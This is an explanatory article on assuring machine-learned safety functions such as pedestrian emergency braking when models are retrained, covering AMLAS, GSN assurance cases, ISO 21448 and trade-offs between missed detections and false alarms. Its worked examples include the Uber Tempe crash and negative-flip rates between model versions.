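# Keeping machine-learned safety functions assured when models change often and safety goals conflict

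## Machine-learned safety functions and why their models keep changing

A safety function is a part of a machine meant to prevent or reduce a particular harm. Automatic emergency braking, for example, applies the brakes when a car is about to hit a pedestrian and the driver has not reacted. It has to find the pedestrian in a camera image, and nobody has managed to write rules that do this reliably. Manufacturers therefore use machine learning, in which a computer derives a model from many labelled examples.

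Engineers often retrain such a model on new images, adjust its settings or move it to another chip, and after each change someone has to establish whether the function is still safe.

### What the learned model contributes

The model is one component of a larger system. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement for a self-driving vehicle. A camera sends frames to an object detector, which draws a box around each object and labels it. A database keeps track of the objects from frame to frame, and a decision component uses it to control the brakes, accelerator and steering. Only the detector needs to be machine-learned, though other components may be.

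To build the detector, engineers collect pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, where each x is an image and each y is the correct answer for it. They assume that some unknown function f links images to answers, and they search for a function h that approximates f. They do this by adjusting the model's parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how far h's answers are from the correct ones. A single frame of high-definition video holds more than six million values, so no collection of images can cover every possible input. The model therefore has to generalise, which means giving correct answers for images not used in its training.

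*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) concludes that perception systems built by machine learning will never be perfect and that designers must plan for their errors. In emergency braking, two errors matter most. A missed detection (false negative) occurs when the model fails to detect something that is there, such as a pedestrian in the road. A false alarm (false positive) occurs when it detects something that is not there, which can cause ghost braking, where the car brakes hard for no reason.

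Detectors usually attach a confidence score to each output, and the decision threshold is the score above which an output triggers an action. If a shape at the roadside scores 0.62, the car brakes with a threshold of 0.6 but drives on with a threshold of 0.7. An engineer can therefore change how the car behaves by adjusting the threshold, without retraining the model.

An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing the conditions under which it was measured. A system's operating conditions are the circumstances engineers designed it for, such as roads, weather and speeds. In driving, they are usually called the operational design domain. Even within those conditions, an average can hide poor performance on some cases. If a detector misses 200 of 10,000 pedestrians in a test, its overall miss rate is 2%. If 500 of those pedestrians were children and it missed 60 of them, its miss rate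 for children is 12%. Teams therefore report results by slice, a subset of the test data defined in advance, such as children or night scenes.

### From a hazard to a requirement on the model

Engineers start from the possible harm and work back towards the model. In car safety, a hazard is a potential source of harm that comes from the vehicle's behaviour, whether or not anything is broken. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers electronic and software faults in the ISO 26262 series. A separate standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), covers systems that behave dangerously while working as built, including emergency intervention systems. ISO (2022) gives the example of a car on a highway that brakes because its emergency braking system misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead. The circumstance that exposes the weakness,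 here whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, is called a triggering condition.

The hazard analysis produces the safety goals, each a top-level statement of a danger the system must avoid. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft that preceded the published standard, equates safety goals with top-level safety requirements. Emergency braking has at least two such goals. The car must brake for a pedestrian in its path, and it must not brake hard when the road is clear, because the driver behind may run into it. That risk of collision makes the second goal a matter of safety rather than comfort.

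A safety goal concerns the whole car, so the team has to convert it into ML safety requirements, which are measurable conditions on the learned model. Paterson and colleagues do this for a stop sign detector. They ask how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver, and how many signs the vehicle will meet over that distance. These figures give a tolerable probability of missing any one sign. The camera takes many frames of each sign, so the decision component gets several chances to register it, and the team can work out how many frames the detector has to get right. The vehicle's speed and worst-case braking determine how far away the detector must recognise the sign. The result is a testable requirement that the detector be correct in 95% of frames within 80 metres of a sign. Further requirements limit false detections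 and errors in the sign's position.

### The assurance case

Engineers use an assurance case to convince a sceptical reader that a system meets a requirement. The case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system has a stated property in a stated context. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Many teams draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, maintains the notation's rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The table sets out a small invented case for a pedestrian detector.

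| Part of the argument | Shape in GSN | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim (GSN: goal) | Rectangle | The detector stays within its limit on missed pedestrians |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Detector version 4; city streets, up to 50 km/h, no snow |
| Reasoning step (strategy) | Parallelogram | Argue separately over daylight and darkness |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Night images hold less detail, so night needs its own evidence |
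| Assumption | Oval marked A | The hazard analysis found every situation in which a miss leads to harm |
| Supporting claims | Rectangles lower down | The detector stays within the limit by day; it stays within the limit at night |
| Evidence (solution) | Circles | Test report for the daylight slice; test report for the night slice |

In a GSN diagram, arrows with solid heads run from a claim down to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads point to context, assumptions and justifications. A "goal" in GSN is any claim, so the term is broader than "safety goal". The diagram may not contain loops, because a claim could then support itself. Context and assumptions apply to everything beneath the point where the author attaches them, but a justification applies only to its own element.

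A diagram of this kind makes an argument easier to challenge. Someone reading the example might ask about dusk, which neither test report obviously covers, and the author would have to add evidence or narrow the claim. SCSC is explicit that using the notation does not make an argument true.

### The six stages of AMLAS

GSN provides a format for the argument but doesn't specify what a team should do to support each claim. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, provides this guidance for models trained on labelled data before release. Its six stages run alongside development, and each ends with a part of the safety case, based on a template from the method. Paterson and colleagues apply all six stages to their stop-sign detector.

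1. Scoping. The team describes the system, its surroundings and the detector's role, and assigns safety requirements to the detector. At this point the requirements do not depend on any machine-learning technique. Missed signs and false signs both appear as dangers.

2. Requirements. The team turns these into ML safety requirements on performance and on robustness, meaning how well the model copes with inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. For the stop signs it lists ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Experts or simulations then check that a model meeting the requirements would in fact make the vehicle safe.

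3. Data. The images must be relevant to the operating conditions, accurately labelled, balanced between types of sign, and complete in covering the listed conditions. In the example the images come from Germany and the vehicle will drive in Britain, so the team removes signs that British roads do not have. Too few images show heavy rain, and the team adds synthetic ones. It divides the data into development data, internal test data and verification data, and keeps the last of these away from the developers.

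4. Learning. The developers train many models, test them on the internal test data and record their decisions in a log. Several models meet the limits on both missed and false signs. The developers choose one for which no other model does better on one error without doing worse on the other, and write down why they prefer its balance.

5. Verification. Testing on the verification data, which deliberately contains a surplus of hard cases, shows whether the model meets its requirements on inputs the developers never used. For the stop signs the team also increases simulated fog until the detector fails, then compares that level with the fog it expects on the road.

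6. Deployment. The team installs the model on the real hardware, checks the assumptions it made about that hardware, tests the integrated system and arranges monitoring. This stage applies again whenever the team updates the component.

Paterson and colleagues warn that a single number can rarely define safe performance, yet the main stage 2 requirement in their example is a minimum mean average precision, a score that combines missed detections, false detections and position errors. A new model could keep the same score while missing more signs and reporting fewer that aren't there. Their remedy is to show separately that the chosen minimum satisfies the stage 1 requirements. A team that skips this check after a model change would not be tracking the trade-off between missed and false detections.

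The stop-sign detector is only an illustration. For fuller applications, Paterson and colleagues cite other work, including safety cases for pedestrian emergency braking and for a wildfire alert system. The wildfire system's two main hazards were missing a real fire and reporting a false one.

### Where the work loops back

AMLAS is more a cycle than a sequence. If verification in stage 5 finds conditions in which the model violates a requirement, the team may have to revise the robustness requirements in stage 2 and collect more data in stage 3. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to models that learn by trial and error, and describes the same return from verification to data management. Before AMLAS, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) had already described how failed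 verification leads back to data or training, and how data from operation leads to new models.

Problems found in use can send developers further back, to the hazard analysis. Paterson and colleagues report on an AI system that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer, where deployment revealed hazards that the designers had not identified. In one, the system correctly classified a sample as positive but marked too little of the tissue on its map. This prompted a review of the hazard analysis, which feeds stage 1. Better training against the old requirements would not have been enough, because they did not cover this hazard.

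ISO 21448 has a comparable loop for the whole driving function. Its clauses run from specification and design (clause 5) through hazards (6) and triggering conditions (7) to modifications that reduce the risk (8), such as altering the system, restricting when the function may operate or handing control to the driver. Clause 8 also includes a step for updating the inputs to specification and design, which returns the team to clause 5. For example, if engineers respond to the road sign that looks like a vehicle by changing the detector or switching off braking in certain places, they have changed the specification. They then have to consider hazards and triggering conditions again before they test known scenarios (10), search for unknown ones (11) and decide whether to recommend release (12).

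Issues found after the sale can also send developers back to earlier steps. Clause 13, which ISO added in the 2022 edition, covers observing the function in operation and evaluating and resolving any issues that arise. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, on testing driver assistance and automated driving, calls the whole process highly iterative.

### What triggers a model change

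The occasions for going round these loops fall into a fairly short list.

- A failed test. Verification finds, say, that the detector breaks its requirement in fog that the vehicle will meet in normal use.

- New data. Roads are open worlds, in which unfamiliar objects appear even inside the operating conditions. When a new type of vehicle turns up, the team has to collect training and verification images of it, retrain the detector and perhaps change how the car plans its path. The National Academies treat this continuous loop as a requirement for any system in an open world.

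- Drift. The situations in service move away from those in the training data. Learned models tend to keep their overall error rate low by accepting more errors on rare cases, so when a rare case becomes common the error rate rises, although nobody has touched the model.

- A new site. A medical imaging model trained at a university hospital may do worse at a hospital that treats mainly veterans or people from rural areas. A car sold in another country meets other road signs.

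- New hardware. A different camera changes the images. A smaller processor may need a compressed model, which stores its parameters at lower precision and can perform worse as a result.

- An incident or complaint. The prostate system is one example, and a run of ghost braking at a particular bridge would be another. The cause may lie in the model, the requirements or the hazard analysis, and the team cannot know which loop it needs until it has investigated.

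- A security fix. Stickers and other physical alterations can fool vision systems. On one established benchmark for resisting such manipulation, the National Academies found that the best models had not got much beyond 70% accuracy, so defences are likely to need repeated revision.

Some of these changes involve no retraining. Raising the decision threshold or placing a check in front of the model changes what the braking function does without changing the model's parameters, and the assurance case must still account for it.

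### Why evidence does not carry over by itself

The incumbent is the model now in use, and the candidate is its proposed replacement. For example, a team might take an incumbent that has passed its night tests and retrain it with additional daytime images of children. In conventional software, an engineer can often trace which functions an edit affects. Retraining, however, usually shifts parameters throughout the network, and the model uses the same parameters for day and night, children and adults. The extra images may therefore have improved or worsened the model's performance at night, and the team can find out only by testing the candidate.

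Retraining can change a model even without new data, because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples. Paterson and colleagues note that each trained model is distinct. The stage 4 models in their example all met the same two requirements but differed in their balance of missed and false signs.

Engineers would like to prove that a candidate keeps the incumbent's good properties, but the National Academies report that formal proof methods cover only narrow kinds of disturbance and do not scale to large networks. This leaves testing as the main source of evidence. Tests sample a model's behaviour at particular inputs, and engineers have to assume that the model responds smoothly between them. That assumption may fail for the candidate even if it held for the incumbent.

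The structure of the assurance case reflects the same dependence, because AMLAS places the model and its data in the argument as context, and context in GSN applies to the whole argument below it. If "version 4" becomes "version 5" in the invented example, the two claims about day and night concern a detector that neither test report covers. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) says authors should keep the case up to date with the system and justify any difference between the basis of the evidence and the context of the claim. Old evidence may therefore still count if someone argues for its relevance.

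The difficulty of that argument depends on the evidence. A hazard analysis does not depend on the model's parameters, so it can often remain valid if the vehicle, its operating conditions and its behaviour in traffic have not changed. Developers can also reuse labelled verification images if they have not used them to tune the candidate model. Measured error rates are harder to reuse because they describe the model that produced them. Even compressing the model puts them in doubt. When Paterson and colleagues convert their finished stop-sign detector to run on a small on-board computer, they repeat verification on that computer before relying on the result.

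## Turning conflicting safety goals into measurable requirements

Making an emergency braking model more sensitive usually reduces missed pedestrians but increases ghost braking. The team therefore has to set testable numerical limits on how much of each error it can accept. Otherwise, the developers will set this tradeoff by default when they pick a decision threshold.

### Finding conflicts before training

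Two safety goals conflict if the crudest way of meeting one breaks the other, and each then needs its own limit. For example, a car that brakes at every shadow will never fail to brake for a pedestrian, but it will often brake needlessly. Switching off its braking function would prevent the needless braking, but the car would then no longer brake for pedestrians.

Goal modelling does the same job more thoroughly. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) applies an established method called KAOS to a simulated car with a learned pedestrian detector and a conventional braking controller. Analysts break a high-level goal, such as safe crossing for pedestrians, into smaller goals and assign each one to a component. They then look for obstacles, which are conditions that could stop the system from meeting a goal. In this example, emergency braking is an obstacle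 to smooth braking, and analysts can see that on the diagram before anyone trains a model.

The method also keeps apart the assumptions about the world (D), the specification of the machine (S) and the requirements of the people affected (R). The aim is

D, S ⊨ R

which means that if the assumptions hold and the machine meets its specification, the requirements follow. Once they had a working detector, Bennaceur and colleagues searched for simulated scenes in which this broke down, varying the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction and the weather. The car failed to brake in some scenes with children, with people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather.

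A team can respond to such a failure by changing the specification (for instance, with new training data or a different threshold), refining the requirement, or revising the assumptions, for example by excluding extreme fog from the operating conditions. The last option looks easiest, but it makes the car safer only if something stops the car from driving in extreme fog.

### When a false alarm is a safety matter

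ISO 21448 includes a test for separating hazards from nuisances. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains it using emergency braking. For each hazard a behaviour could create, analysts ask whether people can generally control the situation and whether it is generally harmless. If at least one answer is yes for every hazard, the behaviour needs no further treatment under the standard. Unintended braking fails the test because the driver behind cannot always avoid a collision, rear-end collisions injure people, and occupants of the braking vehicle may fall. A brief warning light for a pedestrian who isn't there would normally pass.

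The danger of a false alarm depends on how the car responds. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) of the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye wrote that manufacturers tuned emergency braking for extremely few false alarms and accepted many more misses as a result. False braking is also more dangerous at high speed, so these systems worked only at low speed. *Vision Zero* proposes braking earlier and more gently. A false alarm would then startle the following driver less, so designers could tolerate more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

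How long an error lasts also matters. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores errors by the braking or steering they would force on the car. In one recorded scene, a phantom object would have required only moderate braking of 1.46 m/s², but it persisted for 24 frames and the lost speed added up to 17.5 m/s, the worst score of the three false alarms examined. The other two phantoms were so far to the side that the car could have passed them without steering. According to the paper, no single score establishes that an event is safety-critical.

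When false braking does count as a hazard, it needs a limit. The example in ISO 21448 requires that the braking function cause unintended braking no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If all vehicles together drive M kilometres a year and have A rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is

B = M / A

With invented figures of 700 billion kilometres and 350,000 collisions, B is 2 million kilometres, so the car may brake without cause at most once in that distance. A safety factor makes this limit stricter, and a second factor allows for collisions that followed justified braking.

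As Betschinske and colleagues point out, this benchmark is conservative in that not every unintended braking leads to a collision. However, emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision, so the benchmark may allow it to add more risk than it removes. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit of one per 2 million kilometres, test vehicles would have to drive about 6 million kilometres without a single unintended braking, assuming such events occur independently and at a constant rate. Few teams could repeat that for every retrained model.

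### From a safety objective to a miss rate

The limit on false braking applies to the whole car. Developers also need a figure for the model itself, and Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives one for an aircraft emergency braking system. The system uses a camera to detect No Entry signs while the aircraft is taxiing and warns the crew when it finds one. Pai's six-step derivation covers only the warning, not automatic braking.

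1. Set the objective from the severity of failure. Pilots also look for the signs themselves, so an earlier safety assessment rated the loss or malfunction of the warning as minor. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

2. Divide up the allowance. A fault tree, which is a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, gives missed signs a share of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight lasts four hours and meets two signs, and Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai labels the result "per flight" in some places and "per taxi operation" in others, but dividing by the number of signs really makes it a limit per sign.

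3. Count the model's chances. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 m/s), the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, the brakes can slow the aircraft at 6 m/s², and the detector must work from up to 85 metres away. Reaction and braking use up about 66 metres, which leaves a little over a second to find the sign. The detector processes 12 images in its time window.

4. Choose a confirmation rule. The system confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. Seven or more misses therefore mean a missed sign.

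5. Solve for the miss rate per image, p. If misses in different images are independent, the probability of missing the sign is

   P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

   where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, and the formula then gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

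6. Size the test set. To keep the measured miss rate within ε of the true one, except with probability δ, a team needs at least

   η ≥ (1 / 2ε²) · ln(2 / δ)

   independent samples. Pai takes half the margin, ε = 0.012, and δ = 0.001, which gives 26,393.

The detector can thus miss one image in ten while the system misses fewer than one sign in 5,000. This generous figure assumes that misses in different images are independent, which Pai acknowledges is false. Consecutive images of a sign look much alike, so glare that hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, the detector misses either all 12 images of a sign or none, so a 10% miss rate per image becomes a 10% miss rate per sign, 500 times the limit.

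Pai replies that the formula serves only to set requirements and that engineers must verify them on realistic, correlated images. This defence is fair if they also test the limit per sign, because a detector can meet the limit per image and still fail badly on whole encounters. Testing the limit per sign takes far more data. Even with no failures, a team would need about 15,000 independent approaches to show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than one sign in 5,000.

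The derivation also leaves out false alarms, which Pai says makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be. The table uses the same formula to compare two confirmation rules with false alarms included. It adds an invented assumption that the detector reports a sign in 10% of images that contain none, again independently.

| Confirmation rule | Chance of missing a real sign | Chance of confirming a sign that isn't there |
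|---|---|---|
| At least 6 of 12 images | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| At least 5 of 12 images | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.3 × 10⁻³ |

Relaxing the rule by one image reduces missed signs to about a fifteenth and multiplies false alerts by eight. A team that limited only missed signs would therefore always relax the rule.

### Errors per image, per encounter and per hour

The aircraft example uses rates per flight hour, per flight, per sign and per image, and a number in one unit means little in another. The table gives the equivalents for emergency braking.

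| Unit | Missed detections | False alarms | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per image | Share of images of pedestrians in which the model misses them | Share of images in which the model reports a phantom | Comparing models during development |
| Per encounter | Share of pedestrians in the car's path for whom it fails to brake in time | Share of harmless situations in which it brakes | Testing the braking function |
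| Per hour or kilometre | Pedestrians missed in that time or distance | Ghost brakings in that time or distance | Judging risk on the road |

Whether a detector's misses outnumber its false alarms can depend on how each is counted. A hypothetical detector misses 1% of pedestrians and reports a phantom pedestrian in 0.01% of images, so as a percentage its miss rate is 100 times its false-alarm rate. Per hour of driving, however, phantoms are about 50 times more common than misses. A camera taking 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, of which about 11 contain a phantom, while a car that meets 20 pedestrians an hour misses one every five hours. If the phantoms come in runs of about 54 images and each run counts as one event, phantoms and misses each occur once every five hours.

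Averages per image also hide the order in which errors occur. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulates interference with a laser sensor and reports that when the vehicle ahead went undetected for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, emergency braking began 0.6 seconds late on average and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as new. At 30 images a second, 0.4 seconds is 12 images, less than 1% of the images from a minute's driving.

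Counting per encounter solves this only if the requirement specifies detection in time to stop. Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, compared several ways of marking out the area that an emergency monitor should watch on a bend. With a simple parallelogram, the monitor detected the obstacle in every trial, but the car still hit it in 36.1% of them because the obstacle entered the area too late for the car to stop.

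The same work shows why a percentage should be reported with its denominator. The monitor's false alarm rate was 22% (4 of 18 harmless trials) in simulations of a braking vehicle ahead and 1.12% (799 of 71,497) in simulations of something crossing the road. Only the second rate is based on enough trials to be a usable estimate.

### Four ways to rank the goals

Once each goal has a number, the team needs a rule for choosing between models that do well on different goals, and four such rules are common.

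- A minimum standard for each goal. The team rejects any model that breaks a limit, however well it does elsewhere.
- A strict priority order. The team compares models on the most important goal and looks at the next goal only if they tie.
- A weighted sum. The team multiplies each error count by a weight and prefers the lowest total.
- Expected harm. The team multiplies each error count by the average injury that such an error causes, and adds up the results.

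In a hypothetical test over a million kilometres, a car using model A fails to brake for 4 pedestrians and brakes 60 times for obstacles that aren't there. With model B, the counts are 6 and 20.

| Rule | Result | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standards: at most 8 misses and 50 ghost brakings | A breaks the second limit, B meets both | B |
| Strict priority: misses first | A has 4, B has 6 | A |
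| Weighted sum: a miss counts as 10 ghost brakings | A scores 100, B scores 80 | B |
| Weighted sum: a miss counts as 25 ghost brakings | A scores 160, B scores 170 | A |
| Expected harm in slow traffic: 0.2 serious injuries per miss, 0.002 per ghost braking | A causes 0.92, B causes 1.24 | A |
| Expected harm in fast traffic: 0.2 per miss, 0.02 per ghost braking | A causes 2.0, B causes 1.6 | B |

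The ranking of the two models reverses even though their test results stay the same. B has two more misses and 40 fewer ghost brakings, so the choice depends on whether one miss is worse than 20 ghost brakings.

Minimum standards are the easiest to test, and they prevent a gain on one goal from offsetting an unacceptable loss on another. However, they don't help the team choose between several models that pass, and sometimes no model passes. Under strict priority, the team would accept a thousand extra ghost brakings to avoid one miss, even if the difference of one miss were due to chance. A weighted sum avoids that extreme, but its weights can be arbitrary, and their meaning changes if someone switches from errors per image to errors per hour.

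Expected harm replaces arbitrary weights with quantities that people can investigate and dispute. It can also count the same error differently depending on the circumstances. In the simulations in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), failing to detect a hazard can lead to a serious accident if the car needs to brake fast and to a minor one if it can brake slowly. However, injury rates per error are often little better than guesses, and total expected harm does not show who gets hurt.

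A sensible approach is to apply minimum standards first, then choose the model with the lowest expected harm among those that pass. The team should repeat the harm calculation over the plausible range of injury rates. If the preferred model changes within that range, the data are not enough to choose one, and someone with the authority to accept the risk has to decide.

### Conflicts beyond missed detections and false alarms

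Precautionary stops reduce immediate risk, but they make the vehicle less available and can create other hazards. Pan and colleagues built a backup monitor for a car's main driving system and set it to keep unnecessary stops rare. In the crossing simulations, it failed to command braking in 24.2% of the collisions that braking could have prevented. They consider this acceptable because they expect the main system to deal first with anything it can see in time. Whether this miss rate is acceptable therefore depends on how well the main system performs, so a team that retrains the main model has to check it again.

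In pedestrian detection, accuracy conflicts with response time. Waiting for more images before braking filters out brief false detections, but a car at 50 km/h travels 4.2 metres during a 0.3-second wait. A larger model may be more accurate but take longer to process each image. Separate limits on accuracy and delay can miss their combined effect, so it is better to require a correct detection by a set distance from the pedestrian.

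Average performance can also improve at the expense of a vulnerable group. Suppose the incumbent is the invented detector described earlier, which missed 2% of all pedestrians but 12% of children. A candidate misses 170 of the same 10,000 pedestrians, including 75 of the 500 children, so the overall miss rate falls to 1.7% while the rate for children rises to 15%. The candidate would still score better on a weighted sum over all pedestrians. Only a separate limit for children would rule it out, and the team has to set that limit before testing and collect enough images of children to measure their miss rate.

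### How a guard against false alarms delayed braking at Uber

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the vehicle's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
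| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | 44.6 to 43.8 | The classification switches between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and the system discards her earlier positions at each switch |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The system recognises an emergency and begins a one-second suppression of braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Suppression ends, and the system sounds an alert and begins to slow gradually |
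| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel |

Uber told investigators that it had added the one-second "action suppression" because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard and plan another path, or the human operator was supposed to take over. The system did not alert the operator when the second began, and she had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system also would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

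The suppression lasted for one of the final 1.2 seconds before impact, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. The system had already failed for more than four seconds to predict the pedestrian's path, so the suppression does not fully explain the crash. The NTSB accepted that a momentary delay may be technically reasonable in a system under development, where engineers expect false alarms. But it criticised combining the delay with the rule against braking to reduce an impact, and concluded that this rule increased the risk of testing on public roads. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving.

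Uber later phased out the suppression and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result is weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur at 45 mph.

A requirement that limited only false alarms would have favoured the suppression. The team also needed a limit on how much the guard could delay braking in a real emergency, and a test of that limit with an inattentive operator. The team could also have assessed gentle braking while the system checked the hazard, similar to what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed.

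### How requirements go wrong in practice

Even well-chosen limits can stop matching the system they govern. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers about the software vehicles use to perceive their surroundings. They use "requirements debt" to mean requirements that teams leave incomplete, inconsistent or out of date and have to sort out later.

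One form of this debt is semantic drift, in which the written requirements no longer match what the model does. For example, a team may retrain a detector to predict where pedestrians will walk as well, but never write down how accurate those predictions must be. Another form is a validation backlog, which grows when software updates arrive faster than the team can test them. New sensors add to the problem because they change the resolution or range that earlier limits assumed. Safety tests also differ between markets. An engineering manager at the supplier Aptiv said that the tests had begun with the European rating scheme Euro NCAP and that individual countries were now adjusting them.

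Saeeda and Abraham also found shifting priorities between accuracy and response time, inconsistent performance thresholds from one release to the next, and unclear policies on regressions. A machine-learning engineer at the robotaxi company Cruise said that the main requirement for a regression was that "it is justified by an improvement somewhere else that may be more important". This lets a team trade one result against another without specifying how much each counts. In a test with dozens of slices, most candidate models will improve somewhere, and a team that chooses its priorities after seeing the results can justify almost any candidate.

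The interviews show that practitioners recognise these problems, but the interviews do not measure how often the problems occur or how many detection errors they cause. Saeeda and Abraham recommend keeping a register of overdue revalidation and compliance gaps, and records that link each version of the requirements to the data and model it applies to. For conflicting safety goals, each record should also state the unit, the operating conditions, the slices with their own limits, the source of each number and the ranking rule. An engineer who later changes the camera or the threshold can then see which limits to recalculate.

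## Why a change that improves one safety property can worsen another

Most side effects of a model change arise because a detector scores every image with the same parameters and applies one threshold to every score. Moving the threshold therefore affects both how many pedestrians the detector finds and how many shadows it mistakes for pedestrians. Retraining can also change the scores of images unrelated to the problem it was meant to fix.

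### Moving the decision threshold

Suppose a team tests its incumbent model on 10,000 pedestrians in the car's path and 10,000 harmless scenes. Some shadows and posters score higher than some real pedestrians, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly. If the team lowers the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5, the car starts braking for every pedestrian, shadow and poster that scored between those values. The table gives invented results for the incumbent and two retrained candidates.

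| Model | Threshold | Missed pedestrians | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0.7 | 320 | 15 |
| Incumbent | 0.6 | 200 | 40 |
| Incumbent | 0.5 | 120 | 100 |
| Candidate 1 | 0.6 | 120 | 100 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.6 | 120 | 45 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.7 | 200 | 20 |

The incumbent's three rows are points on its trade-off curve, along which reducing one type of error always increases the other. Candidate 1's totals at a threshold of 0.6 are the same as the incumbent's at 0.5. Candidate 1 seems much better at finding pedestrians when both models use 0.6, but the team could have achieved the same totals by changing only the incumbent's threshold.

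Candidate 2 has a better curve. At a threshold of 0.7, it misses as many pedestrians as the incumbent does at 0.6, with half the false alarms. A comparison at 0.6 alone would not show this, because candidate 2 has five more false alarms than the incumbent at that threshold and looks like another trade-off. Scores from different models are not on a common scale, so it is better to compare models at equal misses or equal false alarms than at equal thresholds.

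Each slice also has its own curve. Candidate 2 could be better overall but worse at night, and no single threshold would then correct both.

### Retraining with a different random seed

The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples. Many sets of parameters give almost the same total error, and the seed influences which one training reaches.

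*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different initial values. Both were right on 78.3% of the test images, but they differed on 10.4% of them. If each model is right on half of the images where they differ, replacing one with the other introduces new errors on about 5.2% of the test images without changing the accuracy.

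Object detectors also vary between training runs. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) reports five training runs of a street-scene detector, with a mean average precision of 51.46 ± 0.82. In *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026), a small study of a plant-disease detector, the first of five seeds gave the best result, 1.08 points above the average. Scores for individual classes varied more than the overall score.

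If a team retrains a model once with extra images of children and it does worse on night images, the cause may be the new images or just the random seed. The team can find out by training with and without the new images, using several seeds for each, but it must still test the particular model it intends to release.

### Negative flips

Total error counts don't show which cases an update broke. In the earlier invented example, the incumbent missed 200 of 10,000 pedestrians and the candidate missed 170. A two-by-two table of the same test might look like this:

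| | Candidate detects | Candidate misses |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent detects | 9,710 | 90 |
| Incumbent misses | 120 | 80 |

The candidate detects 120 pedestrians whom the incumbent missed (positive flips) and misses 90 whom the incumbent detected (negative flips), so it detects 30 more overall. The same totals could also occur with no negative flips or with 170.

Yan and colleagues define the negative flip rate as

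NFR = (cases the old model gets right and the new model gets wrong) / (all test cases)

which is 90 / 10,000 = 0.9% here. Not everyone uses this denominator. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the cases that the old model got right, which gives 90 / 9,800, or 0.92%. The two figures are close for an accurate detector, but if the old model is right only half the time, one is double the other.

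A more accurate candidate has fewer errors of every kind, so its flip rate tends to be low anyway. To allow for this, Yan and colleagues also calculate a relative rate, which divides the NFR by the rate that would result if the two models' errors were independent:

relative NFR = NFR / [(1 − old error rate) × new error rate]

In the example, this is 0.009 / (0.98 × 0.017), or about 54%. If the errors had been independent, there would have been about 167 negative flips instead of 90.

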